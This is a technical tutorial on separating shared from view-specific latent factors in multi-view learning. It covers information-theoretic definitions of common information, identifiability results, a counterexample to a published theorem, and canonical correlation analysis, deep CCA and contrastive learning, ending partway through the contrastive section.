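# Separating shared from view-specific latent factors, and what the separation reveals

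## What shared and view-specific factors are

Multi-view learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with several observations of the same thing, such as an image and its caption, the activity of two brain regions at one moment, or the activations of two neural networks on the same input. Each observation is called a *view*, or a *modality* when the views are different types of data. *Latent factors* are hidden variables that help generate the views. Some are shared, meaning they influence every view, and others are view-specific, meaning they influence only one. Researchers try to separate the two kinds using only the paired observations.

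Koukuntla, Kaminsky and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data*, built a simple example from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. View A is an image of a digit, and view B is the same image rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Digit identity is a *shared factor* because it influences both images. The angle is a *view-specific factor* (many papers write "private") because it influences only the second image and can't be inferred from the first. Line thickness is also shared, since rotation doesn't change it, so it is correct to find it among the shared factors along with digit identity.

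### The two-view model

Write s for the shared factors, z_A and z_B for the view-specific ones, and x_A and x_B for the two observations. The general model is then

x_A = g_A(s, z_A),  x_B = g_B(s, z_B),

where g_A and g_B may be any functions, however nonlinear. The model also assumes that s, z_A and z_B are *statistically independent*: knowing one changes nothing about the distribution of the others. It follows that z_B carries no information about x_A, nor z_A about x_B.

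Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and the difference matters in practice because correlation is much easier to compute. Koukuntla and colleagues give an example with four points: (−1, 1), (1, −1), (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). The correlation between the coordinates is zero, yet the first coordinate determines the second. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. In this example it is 2 bits if the four points are equally likely.

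Nobody observes s, z_A or z_B directly, so a method estimates them with an *encoder*, a function from an observation to estimated factors. It often checks the estimates with a *decoder*, a function from estimated factors back to an observation. For the digits, one encoder might extract the angle from view B and another might extract the digit's shape from view A. A decoder would then redraw the turned digit from the shape and angle.

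Whether a factor is shared depends on which views are collected. Damianou, Lawrence and Ek (2016), in *Multi-view Learning as a Nonparametric Nonlinear Inter-Battery Factor Analysis*, use the example of a person's three-dimensional pose and their outline in an image. A person can have the same outline facing toward the camera or away from it, so the direction they face is specific to the pose view. Body shape is specific to the outline. If the outline is replaced with an ordinary photograph, which shows the face or the back of the head, the direction becomes shared.

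The bigger difficulty is that the model can describe any joint distribution of two views, as Koukuntla and colleagues point out, and usually in many ways. For example, some handwritten digits lean before anybody rotates them. In the experimenters' account, the lean is part of the digit, view A has no factor of its own, and view B's own factor is the rotation they applied. But they chose the rotation uniformly from the whole circle, so the final orientation of the copy is independent of the original lean. If the lean is also unrelated to the digit's shape, a second account fits equally well, however many images are collected. In that account, the shared part is the shape without any orientation, the lean is specific to view A, and the final orientation is specific to view B.

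In factor analysis, infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well, but researchers attach different "meanings" to them. Damianou and colleagues call this long-standing problem fundamental to factor analysis. Choosing among the solutions requires information from outside the data.

### Separating blocks and isolating single factors

*Separation* means placing shared and view-specific information in different parts of a representation. This is a more modest aim than isolating every factor, which would require one coordinate for digit identity, another for line thickness, and so on. A method can perfectly separate shared from view-specific information in the digits and still return a shared block in which every coordinate responds to both identity and thickness. This mixing may not affect prediction, but it makes the coordinates much harder for a person to interpret one at a time.

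A method that forces every coordinate to be independent of every other cannot faithfully represent some latent variables, such as an angle. Representing an angle as a point on a circle takes two coordinates, its cosine and sine. Over a full turn these are uncorrelated but not independent, because their squares always sum to one. Koukuntla and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work. Their method, SPLICE, seeks independence between the view-specific block of one view and the observations of the other view, but lets the coordinates within a block depend on one another.

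### Several definitions of "shared"

When someone has constructed the data and can list its factors, it is good enough to define a shared factor as one that influences both views. With real recordings, only the joint distribution of the views is available, so the definition has to be based on that. Information theorists have proposed several conflicting definitions of this kind.

Gács and Körner (1973), in *Common Information Is Far Less Than Mutual Information*, defined the shared part of two variables X and Y as whatever can be computed from either one alone. Formally, it is the variable W with the largest entropy (uncertainty, measured in bits) such that W = f(X) = g(Y) for some functions f and g. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate this with two camera systems at a road junction. One labels an object "car", while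 the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". Both systems can infer "light vehicle" from their own labels, so it is common information, but "sedan" is not, because only the second system can identify it.

W must have the same value every time whether it is computed from the first variable or the second, which is possible only if the variables' values fall into matching groups. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof that two parties holding long sequences of paired samples still can't extract anything in common unless the joint distribution is a block matrix.

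Two years after Gács and Körner, Aaron Wyner instead defined the shared variable W as one that explains all the dependence between X and Y. Given W, X and Y are conditionally independent, so knowing one provides no further information about the other. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two microphones recording one speaker, each with its own background noise. The voice accounts for all the dependence between the recordings, though neither recording determines the voice exactly. Many variables W can make X and Y conditionally independent, and Wyner's common information is the smallest mutual information I(X,Y;W) between the pair and any such W.

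The shared factor s in the two-view model always meets Wyner's condition, because with s fixed, x_A varies only through z_A and x_B only through z_B, and z_A and z_B are independent. But s need not meet Gács and Körner's condition, because the model doesn't guarantee that either view alone determines s.

Mutual information is a third candidate. It measures the dependence between X and Y, but in general there is no corresponding variable W. For discrete variables, it is at least Gács and Körner's quantity and at most Wyner's. All three are equal when a common part that can be computed from either view alone explains all the dependence. For example, if A, B and C are independent fair coin flips, X = (A, B) and Y = (A, C), then the shared part is A and all three quantities equal 1 bit.

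The leaning digits are, in idealised form, another such case. Each image determines the digit's shape apart from its orientation, and the two images are independent once that shape is known. Both definitions therefore support the second account of the digits over the experimenters' own. To the extent that a 9 is an upside-down 6, the two are indistinguishable in view B, so the difference between them is not strictly shared.

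### Two Gaussian variables with correlation 0.5

The definitions give different results even for simple data, such as two jointly Gaussian variables X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ = 0.5.

Their mutual information follows from the standard formula:

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) = −½ log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.21 bits.

Gács and Körner's quantity is 0. If some non-constant f(X) always equalled some g(Y), the two functions would have correlation 1, but functions of a Gaussian pair can't have a correlation above |ρ|, which is 0.5 here. So f(X) and g(Y) can always be equal only if both are constant, and a constant carries no information. The quantity is still 0 when the correlation is 0.99.

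For Wyner's quantity, it helps to build a W. Take independent standard Gaussians W, N₁ and N₂ and set

X = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) N₁,  Y = √ρ W + √(1−ρ) N₂.

This gives X and Y the right variances and correlation, and once W is fixed, only the independent noise terms vary. W has correlation √ρ with each variable, so it shares −½ log₂(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 bits with each. For any W that makes X and Y conditionally independent, I(X,Y;W) = I(X;W) + I(Y;W) − I(X;Y). Here, I(X,Y;W) is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.21, or about 0.79 bits.

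That shows only that 0.79 is achievable. Xu, Liu and Chen (2013), in *Wyner's Common Information*, extended Wyner's definition beyond discrete variables and obtained a closed form for the Gaussian minimum, which Karakasis and Saad give as ½ log₂((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)). At ρ = 0.5 this is ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79, so no other W gives a lower value.

The shared part of these two variables is therefore 0, 0.21 or 0.79 bits, depending on the definition, and all three values are correct. Which definition to use depends on the purpose. If two parties must each arrive at the same value without consulting each other, the shared part is zero, and any method that reports a shared variable has relaxed the requirement of exact agreement. If the aim is to explain or reproduce the dependence, Wyner's W is the right variable, but no encoder can recover it exactly. However much data is available, the best estimate of W from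 X alone captures half of its variance, and the best estimate from X and Y together captures two thirds.

The dependence between X and Y also doesn't determine how much of each variable is shared. In the construction above, W accounts for half the variance of X and half that of Y. But if X has a weight of a on W, Y has a weight of 0.5/a, and the noise is adjusted to keep both variances fixed, the joint distribution is the same for any a between 0.5 and 1. W can therefore account for anywhere from a quarter to all of X's variance. Wyner's criterion selects the even split because that W carries the least information about X and Y, but the process that generated the data may have used a different split.

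Adding views beyond two can lower Gács and Körner's quantity while raising Wyner's. Suppose each pair of three views shares one coin flip, with a different coin for each pair. No flip is common to all three views, so Gács and Körner's quantity is zero. Wyner's is 3 bits, because W has to account for all three pairwise dependences. A factor that influences two of the three views is neither shared by all nor specific to one, so a method that allows only those two kinds of factor cannot represent it properly.

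### Origins

The problem is much older than neural networks. Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, opened with marksmen firing side by side, whose shots stray partly through individual error and partly through common causes such as the wind. His method, canonical correlation analysis, relates two sets of measurements, such as mental tests and physical measurements, by finding the weighted sum of each set that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the other. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker came closer to the present formulation with inter-battery factor analysis, described first in a memorandum, *A Factor Analysis Method for Critical Experiments* (1954), and then in *An Inter-Battery Method of Factor Analysis* (1958). One group of people takes two batteries of tests, and the analyst derives factors from the correlations between the batteries, which yields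 only the factors common to both. Kristof (1965), in *Orthogonal Inter-Battery Factor Analysis*, added a way to obtain the battery-specific factors. According to Damianou and colleagues, machine-learning researchers rediscovered the idea in the 2000s. Damianou and colleagues then replaced Tucker's linear maps with nonlinear ones. Neural versions of canonical correlation analysis appeared in 2013 and at first estimated only the shared part. Later methods, including SPLICE and the method in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision* (2021), also estimate the view-specific parts.

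### Interpreting the data and interpreting a network

The wind in Hotelling's example is a fact about the world that could be checked with a wind gauge. In most work on multiple views, the views are likewise recordings, and researchers who identify a shared factor are making a claim about the process that produced them. When Koukuntla and colleagues treat two brain regions as two views, they are making a claim about the brain.

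Researchers can apply the same mathematics to trained networks by treating the networks' activations as the views, but a shared factor then means something different. Suppose two image classifiers both receive the rotated digits. The angle was specific to one view when the views were images, but it now influences both classifiers' activations and may well appear as a shared factor, possibly only because both received the same rotated images. This would not show that either classifier uses the angle to reach its answer, which has to be tested with an experiment on the classifier.

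The model that separates the factors is usually a trained network too, so its outputs are easy to confuse with the factors that generated the views. Karakasis and Saad therefore distinguish a *common factor*, which is a latent variable in the process that generated the views, from a *common representation*, which is what the encoders' outputs have been trained to agree on. Flexible enough encoders can learn to agree on the training samples even when the views have nothing in common. Agreement between two encoders on a coordinate is therefore evidence only about the encoders until further checks show that the views share a factor.

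## Checking whether the data allow the factors to be recovered

A model can reproduce every observation perfectly and still have the wrong factors. The two accounts of the leaning digits differed on whether the lean was shared, and no number of images could have settled the question. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, call two models *observationally equivalent* when they assign the same probability to every possible observation. A training procedure that scores models only by their fit to the data gives equivalent models the same score, so it can't identify the true one.

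Factors are *identifiable* under a set of assumptions if all models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of observed data have the same factors, up to a stated class of transformations. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, define two versions that differ in the transformations they allow. *Block-wise* identifiability means that the estimated block ŝ equals h(s), where s is the true block and h is a smooth invertible function. The estimated block contains exactly the information in the true block, but each of its coordinates may mix several factors. *Component-wise* identifiability means that each estimated coordinate is an invertible function of a single true factor. Separating shared from view-specific information requires only the block-wise version.

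### Why one view is not enough

Suppose that the thickness a and slant b of a handwritten digit are independent standard Gaussians, and that together they determine the image, x = g(a, b). Now define

u = (a + b)/√2,  v = (a − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder can compute a and b from them and then apply g, which generates the same images with the same frequencies. An encoder that returns u and v therefore passes every test that uses only the images, including a test of independence, even though each of its outputs mixes thickness with slant.

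Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they are Gaussian. One can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on every old one, and infinitely many rotations have this effect. So no method can recover the factors from single observations without some restriction on the models and the data. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, cite this theorem and a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen to explain why researchers turned to multiple views.

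For the same reason, shared and view-specific factors cannot be separated using a single view. Even if thickness were shared with another view and slant were not, nothing in this image would distinguish a from u.

### What the second view adds

Suppose that two encoders, one for each view, produce outputs that always agree. Written in terms of the true factors, the output for view A is some function h_A(s, z_A) and the output for view B is some function h_B(s, z_B), so

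h_A(s, z_A) = h_B(s, z_B)

for every combination of values that can occur. Hold s and z_B fixed and let z_A vary. The right side stays the same, so the left side must too, which means that h_A doesn't depend on z_A. By the same reasoning h_B doesn't depend on z_B, and both outputs are functions of s alone. A mixture such as (s + z_A)/√2 can't pass this test, because view B contains no information about z_A.

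This is the core of the first theorem in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*. The theorem also requires each full encoder, including both its shared and view-specific outputs, to be invertible. Otherwise the shared output could be a constant, which would match perfectly across views but carry no information. The theorem shows that ŝ = γ(s) for some unknown invertible function γ. This recovery is block-wise because the shared factors can still be mixed with one another, as in the thickness-and-slant example. The theorem assumes that the number of shared dimensions is known.

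It also assumes unlimited data. Another theorem covers the case of N samples and bounds how strongly the estimated shared block responds to changes in the view-specific factors, measured by the average squared derivative. One term in the bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving that term takes about eight times as much data. Another term reflects the mismatch between the encoders and the functions they need to represent, which more data can't reduce. A larger network can reduce the mismatch, but it needs more samples.

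All of this depends on knowing which observations in the two views belong together. Timilsina, Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Identifiable Shared Component Analysis of Unpaired Multimodal Mixtures*, study the simpler case in which each view is a linear mixture of its factors. With paired samples, ordinary canonical correlation analysis recovers the shared factors up to an invertible matrix. Without pairs, a method can only look for projections of the two views that have the same distribution. If every factor is Gaussian, a view-specific factor rescaled to unit variance has the same distribution as a shared one, so matching distributions can't distinguish them. Their theorem for unpaired data therefore requires the joint distributions of the factors to differ sufficiently between the views. To align the two estimates, it also requires conditions on the shared factors, such as independence and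 non-Gaussian distributions. The method often gave poor results in some of their applications, and they suspect that the real data didn't meet the conditions.

### Guarantees for other kinds of views

In self-supervised learning, researchers often create the second view by altering an image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, define content as whatever the alteration leaves unchanged, and style as the rest. They assume that the same smooth invertible function generates both images, and that every style variable has some chance of changing. They prove that encoders recover the content as a block if they agree on every pair of images while keeping as much information as possible.

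Style can depend on content, and the styles of the two images may be strongly correlated. A slight shift in colour leaves the two hues almost equal, but hue still counts as style because the encoders' outputs must match exactly. A variable that the alterations never change counts as content, even if the experimenter considers it style, so orientation is content if none of the alterations rotate the images.

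Daunhawer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, let a different function generate each view, which is necessary for pairs such as an image and its caption. They also recover the shared factors as a block, using contrastive learning, which trains encoders to tell true pairs from mismatched ones. Neither of these results recovers the view-specific factors. Benhamza and colleagues add that both treat the second view as a perturbed version of the first, which may not accurately describe two instruments that measure different things.

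With more than two views, some factors may influence several views but not all. Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, let each view depend on its own subset of the latent factors, again through a smooth invertible function. For any chosen set of views, they recover as a block the factors that influence every view in the set. In a continuous version of the three-coin example, each pair of views shares one factor and no factor influences all three. Comparing the views two at a time recovers each factor, although comparing all three at once finds nothing.

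Benhamza and colleagues aim for more in the same setting. Their example is a patient with a brain scan, a blood test and a genetic test, where inflammation affects the scan and the blood test. Their first theorem recovers the factors that each group of views shares, as blocks. They claim that their second recovers both the shared and the view-specific factors component-wise, without assuming a particular distribution for them. The second theorem requires sparse causal links among the factors. It also requires that for every view there is another such that no view, including those two, shares factors with both. Two views that share a factor can't meet this requirement, because each shares factors with itself and with the other. The second theorem therefore needs at least three views and doesn't apply to the basic two-view problem.

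### A test case: rotating the view-specific factor

According to the second theorem in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, the view-specific factors can be recovered from two views. The theorem keeps the constraints of the first and adds that each encoder's shared and view-specific outputs must be statistically independent. Its conclusion is that the view-specific output is then an invertible function of z_A alone, but there appears to be a counterexample.

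Suppose that the digits in view A are off-centre, and let z_A be the displacement, a pair of independent standard Gaussians (one horizontal, one vertical). Let s be the thickness of the stroke, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

z′ = R(θ(s)) z_A,

where R(θ) rotates the plane by the angle θ, and θ(s) is any smooth function of s that isn't constant. Taking θ(s) = s, in radians, will do.

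At every thickness, z′ is a rotated standard Gaussian, which is again a standard Gaussian, so z′ is independent of s. Together, s and z′ still reconstruct the image exactly, because z_A = R(−θ(s)) z′. But z′ is not a function of z_A alone. A displacement of one unit to the right gives z′ = (1, 0) when s = 0 and about (0.54, 0.84) when s = 1.

An encoder that returns s and z′ meets every condition in the theorem:

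- The true factors s, z_A and z_B are independent, and smooth invertible functions generate the views.
- The encoder is invertible and differentiable.
- Its shared output has mean 0 and variance 1, and agrees perfectly with the shared output for view B.
- Its two outputs are independent. The paper's notation asks only that each shared coordinate be independent of each view-specific coordinate, and here the whole of z′ is independent of s.

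None of the assumptions appears to exclude this case, so the theorem seems false as stated when a view-specific part has two or more dimensions.

The error seems to be in the step of the proof that has to show that the view-specific output z′ doesn't change when s changes and z_A stays fixed. The argument is that since the two outputs are independent, z′ can stay constant while the shared output takes any value, and the derivative of a constant is zero. But keeping z′ constant while s changes requires changing z_A. If z_A stays at (1, 0), then z′ = (cos s, sin s), which moves at a constant rate as s changes. Independence fixes the distribution of z′ at each value of s, but it doesn't prevent individual points from moving.

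This is Locatello and colleagues' construction with a rotation angle that depends on s. It therefore works for any two or more independent view-specific factors that have a density, Gaussian or not.

This doesn't work when there is only one view-specific factor. At each value of s, the map from z_A to the encoder's output must either preserve order or reverse it, and its output must have the same distribution for every s. Only one increasing map and one decreasing map can do this, and the encoder can't switch between them as s varies continuously. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds in one dimension, at least when s ranges over a connected set. The paper's simulation used one view-specific factor per view, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

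The rotation causes no leakage, since z′ carries zero bits about s and no predictor could read the thickness from it. But it makes z′ harder to interpret, because the same value, (1, 0), means "to the right" for a digit of average thickness and "down and to the right" for a thicker one. If the angles θ(s) are spread evenly over the whole circle, z′ alone gives the digit's distance from the centre but no information about its direction. Swapping view-specific parts between images also fails, because combining the z′ of one digit with the s of another in a decoder turns the displacement by the difference between their angles.

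Excluding the rotation takes extra information or an extra preference. One candidate is a preference for models in which each observed variable depends on few latent factors, which Zheng and colleagues build into training. If some pixels respond to the direction of the displacement but not to the thickness, they depend on one of the original factors but on both of the rotated factors in z′, so the original factors give the sparser model. If every pixel responds to both direction and thickness, the original and rotated factors have the same pattern of dependence, and a preference for sparsity can't exclude the rotation.

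### Whether each view determines the shared factor

The invertibility assumption means that x_A alone determines both s and z_A, and that x_B alone determines both s and z_B. The experimenters' account of the leaning digits violates this strong requirement. A digit that leans 10 degrees and is then turned by 20 looks the same as one that leans 20 and is turned by 10, so view B can't determine the lean. A method that relies on the theorem will therefore return the rival account, in which only the shape is shared, even though the experimenters know they rotated the digits.

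Noise in the recordings, as with the two microphones, also breaks the assumption of exact agreement, so the theorems that require it don't apply. Han and colleagues analyse a model with noise of this kind. Each view has a hidden source v_i = A_i s + n_i, where s contains the shared factors, A_i is a matrix and n_i is noise specific to that view. An unknown smooth invertible function turns v_i into the observation. The shared factors and noise terms are all independent standard Gaussians. If a source coordinate is just one shared factor plus one noise term, its correlation with the matching coordinate in another view is 0.5, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian variables.

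Nonlinear canonical correlation analysis provably recovers the directions within each source along which two views correlate, up to a rotation or reflection. With three or more views, combining the pairwise correlations isolates the directions correlated across all the views. This removes the directions that carry only noise, but it can't remove noise added along the shared directions, so the output is still a noisy version of the shared factors.

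The theorem also requires the correlations to be suitably spaced. Suppose one shared direction has a correlation of 0.9 between the views and another has 0.5. If two Gaussian variables have correlation t, their squares have correlation t², so the square of the first direction has a correlation of 0.81. An encoder with two outputs, trained to maximise total correlation, will return the first direction and its square and miss the second direction. This can't happen if the weaker correlation is greater than the square of the stronger one.

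When the sharing is exact, s has a correlation of 1 between the views, and so does every function of s. The theorems about exact sharing therefore identify s only up to a distortion. In the Gaussian model, noise makes nonlinear functions of a shared direction correlate less between the views than the direction itself, so the direction can be distinguished from them.

Encoders that agree perfectly may still miss some of what the views share. Karakasis and Saad point out that a correlation of 1 between two functions, one of each view, proves that the views have a common part, but the functions may capture only a coarser version of it. For example, if two road cameras can both tell cars, vans and lorries apart, encoders that output only "lorry" or "not a lorry" will agree perfectly but lose the distinction between cars and vans.

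### View-specific factors that depend on the shared ones

The two-view model assumes that z_A is independent of s, which is often unrealistic. For example, a microphone might distort more when the speaker is louder. The distortion z_A affects only recording A, but it depends on the loudness s, which affects both. Suppose the distortions in A and B are conditionally independent given the loudness.

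The shared factor can still be recovered, because the argument for two views requires only that z_A can vary while s and z_B stay fixed, and conditional independence allows this. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also let style depend on content. Benhamza and colleagues do too, and they require causal influence to run only from shared factors to view-specific ones.

The view-specific part is harder to recover. Let z_A = s + n, where s and n are independent standard Gaussians. A method that makes its view-specific output independent of s returns n, or an invertible function of n, instead of z_A. Here n is the distortion beyond what the loudness predicts, which may be useful but accounts for only half of the variance of z_A. Dropping the independence constraint doesn't help, because z_A + ks then fits the data equally well for any number k, and so does any other function of s and z_A that is invertible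 in z_A. Each of these is still conditionally independent of z_B given s. None of the theorems described here determines z_A from two views in this case, and it is an open question what realistic extra assumption would.

### Questions to ask before training

Zheng and colleagues warn that researchers can rarely verify identifiability assumptions in practice, and that even mild violations break most guarantees. Going through the assumptions for a particular dataset is still useful, because some have consequences that the data can contradict.

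- **Do the paired observations really belong together?** The collection records should answer this. Shuffling the pairs and checking whether the dependence between the views disappears is a useful test, but it can't show where the dependence came from.
- **Does each view alone determine the shared factor?** The data can provide evidence against this. If good encoders with plenty of data can't reach near-perfect agreement on new pairs, the assumption is probably false. Near-perfect agreement shows that the views have something in common, but not that the encoders found all of it.
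- **Could different factor values produce the same observation?** The data can't answer this, because the observations would be identical. It takes knowledge of how the views arose, such as knowing that lean and rotation add up.
- **Are the view-specific factors independent of the shared ones?** This can't be checked from the data either. Any continuous z_A that depends on s can be replaced by a variable that doesn't, as n replaced the distortion above, and both descriptions fit equally well.
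- **Do the shared factors explain all the dependence between the views?** Nobody can test this before training, since it requires an estimate of s. Afterwards, any dependence that remains once the estimate is fixed suggests that the estimate is missing something.
- **Does any view-specific part have more than one dimension?** If so, independence and perfect reconstruction can't exclude a rotation that depends on s. The data alone won't reveal whether one has occurred, so someone who needs the individual factors will need labels, controlled changes to one factor at a time, or a justified assumption such as sparsity.
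- **If there are more than two views, which of them does each factor influence?** Comparing different subsets of the views can answer this, provided that the assumptions above hold for each subset.

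## Extracting what the views share

Two encoders that output zero for every observation agree perfectly, but they extract nothing. Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton met this problem when they trained two small networks on neighbouring patches of stereo images, which had only the depth of the scene in common. Penalising the squared difference between the outputs usually made both networks produce the same constant. They therefore measured agreement relative to how much the outputs vary, and maximised

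½ log [V(a + b) / V(a − b)],

where a and b are the two outputs and V is the variance over the training examples. If a and b have equal variances and correlation ρ, the ratio inside the logarithm is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so this amounts to maximising the correlation, as Karakasis and Saad point out. The expression is also Wyner's common information for two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ.

Any method that looks for agreement between views must rule out the trivial case where the outputs agree because they are the same for every input. Canonical correlation analysis and its deep version fix the variance of the outputs. Contrastive learning compares true pairs with mismatched ones, and reconstruction methods require the outputs to predict an observation.

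### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for two lists of weights, q_A and q_B, that maximise

corr(q_A · x_A, q_B · x_B).

Rescaling the weights doesn't change the correlation, so CCA can scale both weighted sums to have variance 1. It then finds a second pair of weighted sums with the highest correlation among those uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The correlations of these pairs are the *canonical correlations*.

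Suppose that two recording stations pick up the same faint signal s, and that each has strong local interference, z_A or z_B. Each station has one sensor that records the signal plus the interference and another that records only the interference:

x_A = (s + z_A, z_A),  x_B = (s + z_B, z_B).

All three factors are independent with mean 0. The variance of s is 1, and the variance of each z is 9.

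Comparing sensors one pair at a time reveals little about what the views share. The first sensors at the two stations each have variance 10, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is only 0.1. Every other pair of sensors from different stations has correlation 0. Principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variance within a view, does no better. The leading component of view A is about 0.73s + 1.41z_A and captures 97% of the variance in that view, but only 3% of the component's variance comes from s.

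CCA finds s in the following steps:

1. Subtract the mean from each view.
2. *Whiten* each view, which means changing its coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In view A, the first coordinate minus the second is s, and the second divided by 3 is z_A/3. These two are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the whitened view is (s, z_A/3). View B becomes (s, z_B/3).
3. Compute the covariance of each whitened coordinate in A with each one in B. The only nonzero entry is the covariance of s with itself, which is 1.
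4. Take the singular value decomposition of this matrix. Its singular values, 1 and 0, are the canonical correlations, and its singular vectors pick out the first whitened coordinate in each view.
5. Convert back to the original coordinates. The weights are (1, −1) in both views, and (s + z_A) − z_A = s.

The second pair of weighted sums consists of z_A/3 and z_B/3, so here CCA also returns the view-specific factors.

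These steps compute the best solution directly, so they can't stop at a poor one. The strength of the view-specific factors matters very little. In the example, the weights (1, −1) would recover s exactly even if the interference were a million times stronger. Noise in individual sensors has a larger effect. If every coordinate also has independent noise of variance 0.5, the highest attainable correlation falls from 1 to 0.51. Making the interference stronger then lowers it only slightly further, toward 0.50.

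Karakasis and Saad describe a use of this property in mobile networks. Two base stations both receive weak signals from phones near the boundary between their cells, mixed with much stronger signals from nearby phones. Because each strong signal reaches mainly one station, CCA can recover the space spanned by the weak ones. They also give a theorem by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos that, for linear mixtures without noise, CCA recovers the shared factors up to an invertible matrix if the recorded values of all the shared and view-specific factors are linearly independent and each view mixes its factors without losing any. These conditions require at least as many samples as there are factors in total, and at least as many measurements in each view as that view has factors.

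CCA's main limitation is that it detects only linear relationships. If s is a standard Gaussian and one view records s while the other records s², CCA finds no correlation.

CCA ignores variance, which is also a weakness in some applications. Damianou and colleagues object that the correlated directions may represent only a small part of the data. In the example, the direction that recovers s has 2.6% of each view's variance, which is fine for someone looking for a faint signal but not for someone who wants a summary of the recordings. Damianou and colleagues add that noise can correlate across views, and CCA will then amplify it. Such noise is a shared factor by the definition used here, so CCA is correct to return it, but it may not be the factor the researcher wanted.

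When samples are few, CCA can also find agreement that isn't there. Suppose there are 100 paired recordings with 60 measurements in each view. A weighted sum of the measurements gives one value per recording, and after centring, all such lists of 100 values lie in a space of 99 dimensions. Each view's weighted sums fill 60 of those dimensions, so the two sets must overlap in at least 60 + 60 − 99 = 21 dimensions. CCA will therefore produce at least 21 perfect correlations, even if the two views are unrelated.

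### Deep canonical correlation analysis

Galen Andrew and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with neural networks in 2013. Deep CCA trains two networks, f_A and f_B, each with D outputs, to maximise the sum of the correlations between matching outputs:

maximise E[f_A(x_A) · f_B(x_B)],

where each network's outputs must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with one another. *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023), by Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, explains why the condition on the mean has to be explicit. A linear function of centred data has mean 0 automatically, but a network's output need not. Without the condition, two networks that always output 1 would have an average square of 1 and an average product of 1, which is a perfect score for a constant.

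Each training step runs the samples through both networks, centres the outputs and applies the linear CCA described above. The objective is the sum of the resulting canonical correlations, and its gradient is used to update the weights. Very small batches work poorly because estimating the covariance matrices requires many samples. Andrew and colleagues got much better results by using the whole training set in every step, though later researchers found that large enough batches suffice.

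Deep CCA can undo nonlinear distortions that linear CCA cannot. It also scales better than kernel CCA, an earlier nonlinear version, because the number of weights in its network doesn't grow with the training set. Kernel CCA needs one coefficient for every training sample and compares each new observation with all of them.

The same flexibility lets the networks produce correlated outputs even when the views share nothing, as Karakasis and Sidiropoulos show. In the simplest case, each network has one output and there are, say, 1,000 training pairs. Suppose both networks output √500 (about 22.4) for the first pair, −√500 for the second, and 0 for the other 998. Each output then has mean 0 and variance (500 + 500)/1,000 = 1, and the correlation between the two is exactly 1. A sufficiently flexible network can fit these values whatever the observations are, so the construction would work just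 as well for images paired with random captions. With D outputs per network, nonzero outputs on D + 1 samples are enough.

The constraints on mean and variance rule out a constant output, but they don't stop flexible networks from finding spurious correlations. Andrew and colleagues also add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix, which keeps it invertible and reduces these correlations. However, Karakasis and Saad note that this regularises the covariance estimate and leaves the networks as flexible as before. The problem is more extreme in kernel CCA, where, with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty, every canonical correlation equals 1 for any dataset of distinct samples.

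Real networks rarely reach such extremes, but a high correlation on the training pairs should still be compared with the correlation on new pairs and with the correlation that the same settings give for unrelated views. He and colleagues found that deep CCA's performance drops sharply as training continues, and related the drop to weight matrices losing rank. They proposed a noise-based penalty that encourages the matrices to keep full rank.

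Deep CCA returns only the shared part. Linear CCA leaves unused directions that could serve as view-specific factors, but a network with D outputs discards the information it doesn't use.

### Contrastive learning

InfoNCE, the standard loss for contrastive learning, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals. They trained models to predict later parts of a sequence from earlier ones, so the two views were the past and future of the same sequence. They applied the method to speech, images, text and reinforcement learning.

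For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp h(x_A⁽ⁱ⁾, x_B⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp h(x_A⁽ⁱ⁾, x_B⁽ʲ⁾) ].

The score h is usually the cosine similarity between the two encoders' outputs, divided by a constant. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true partner of x_A⁽ⁱ⁾ among all N candidates. If each encoder gives the same output for every input, all candidates get equal probability and the loss is log N, the same as for random guessing, so minimizing it no longer favors constant outputs.

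To see why this keeps what predicts the other view, consider the best possible score. Given x_A, the probability that a candidate x_B is the true partner is proportional to

p(x_B | x_A) / p(x_B),

which is how much more likely x_B becomes once x_A is known. The best score is the logarithm of this ratio, plus any term that is the same for all candidates. A factor specific to view A doesn't affect the ratio, because it doesn't change the probability of anything in view B. A factor specific to view B affects the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels.

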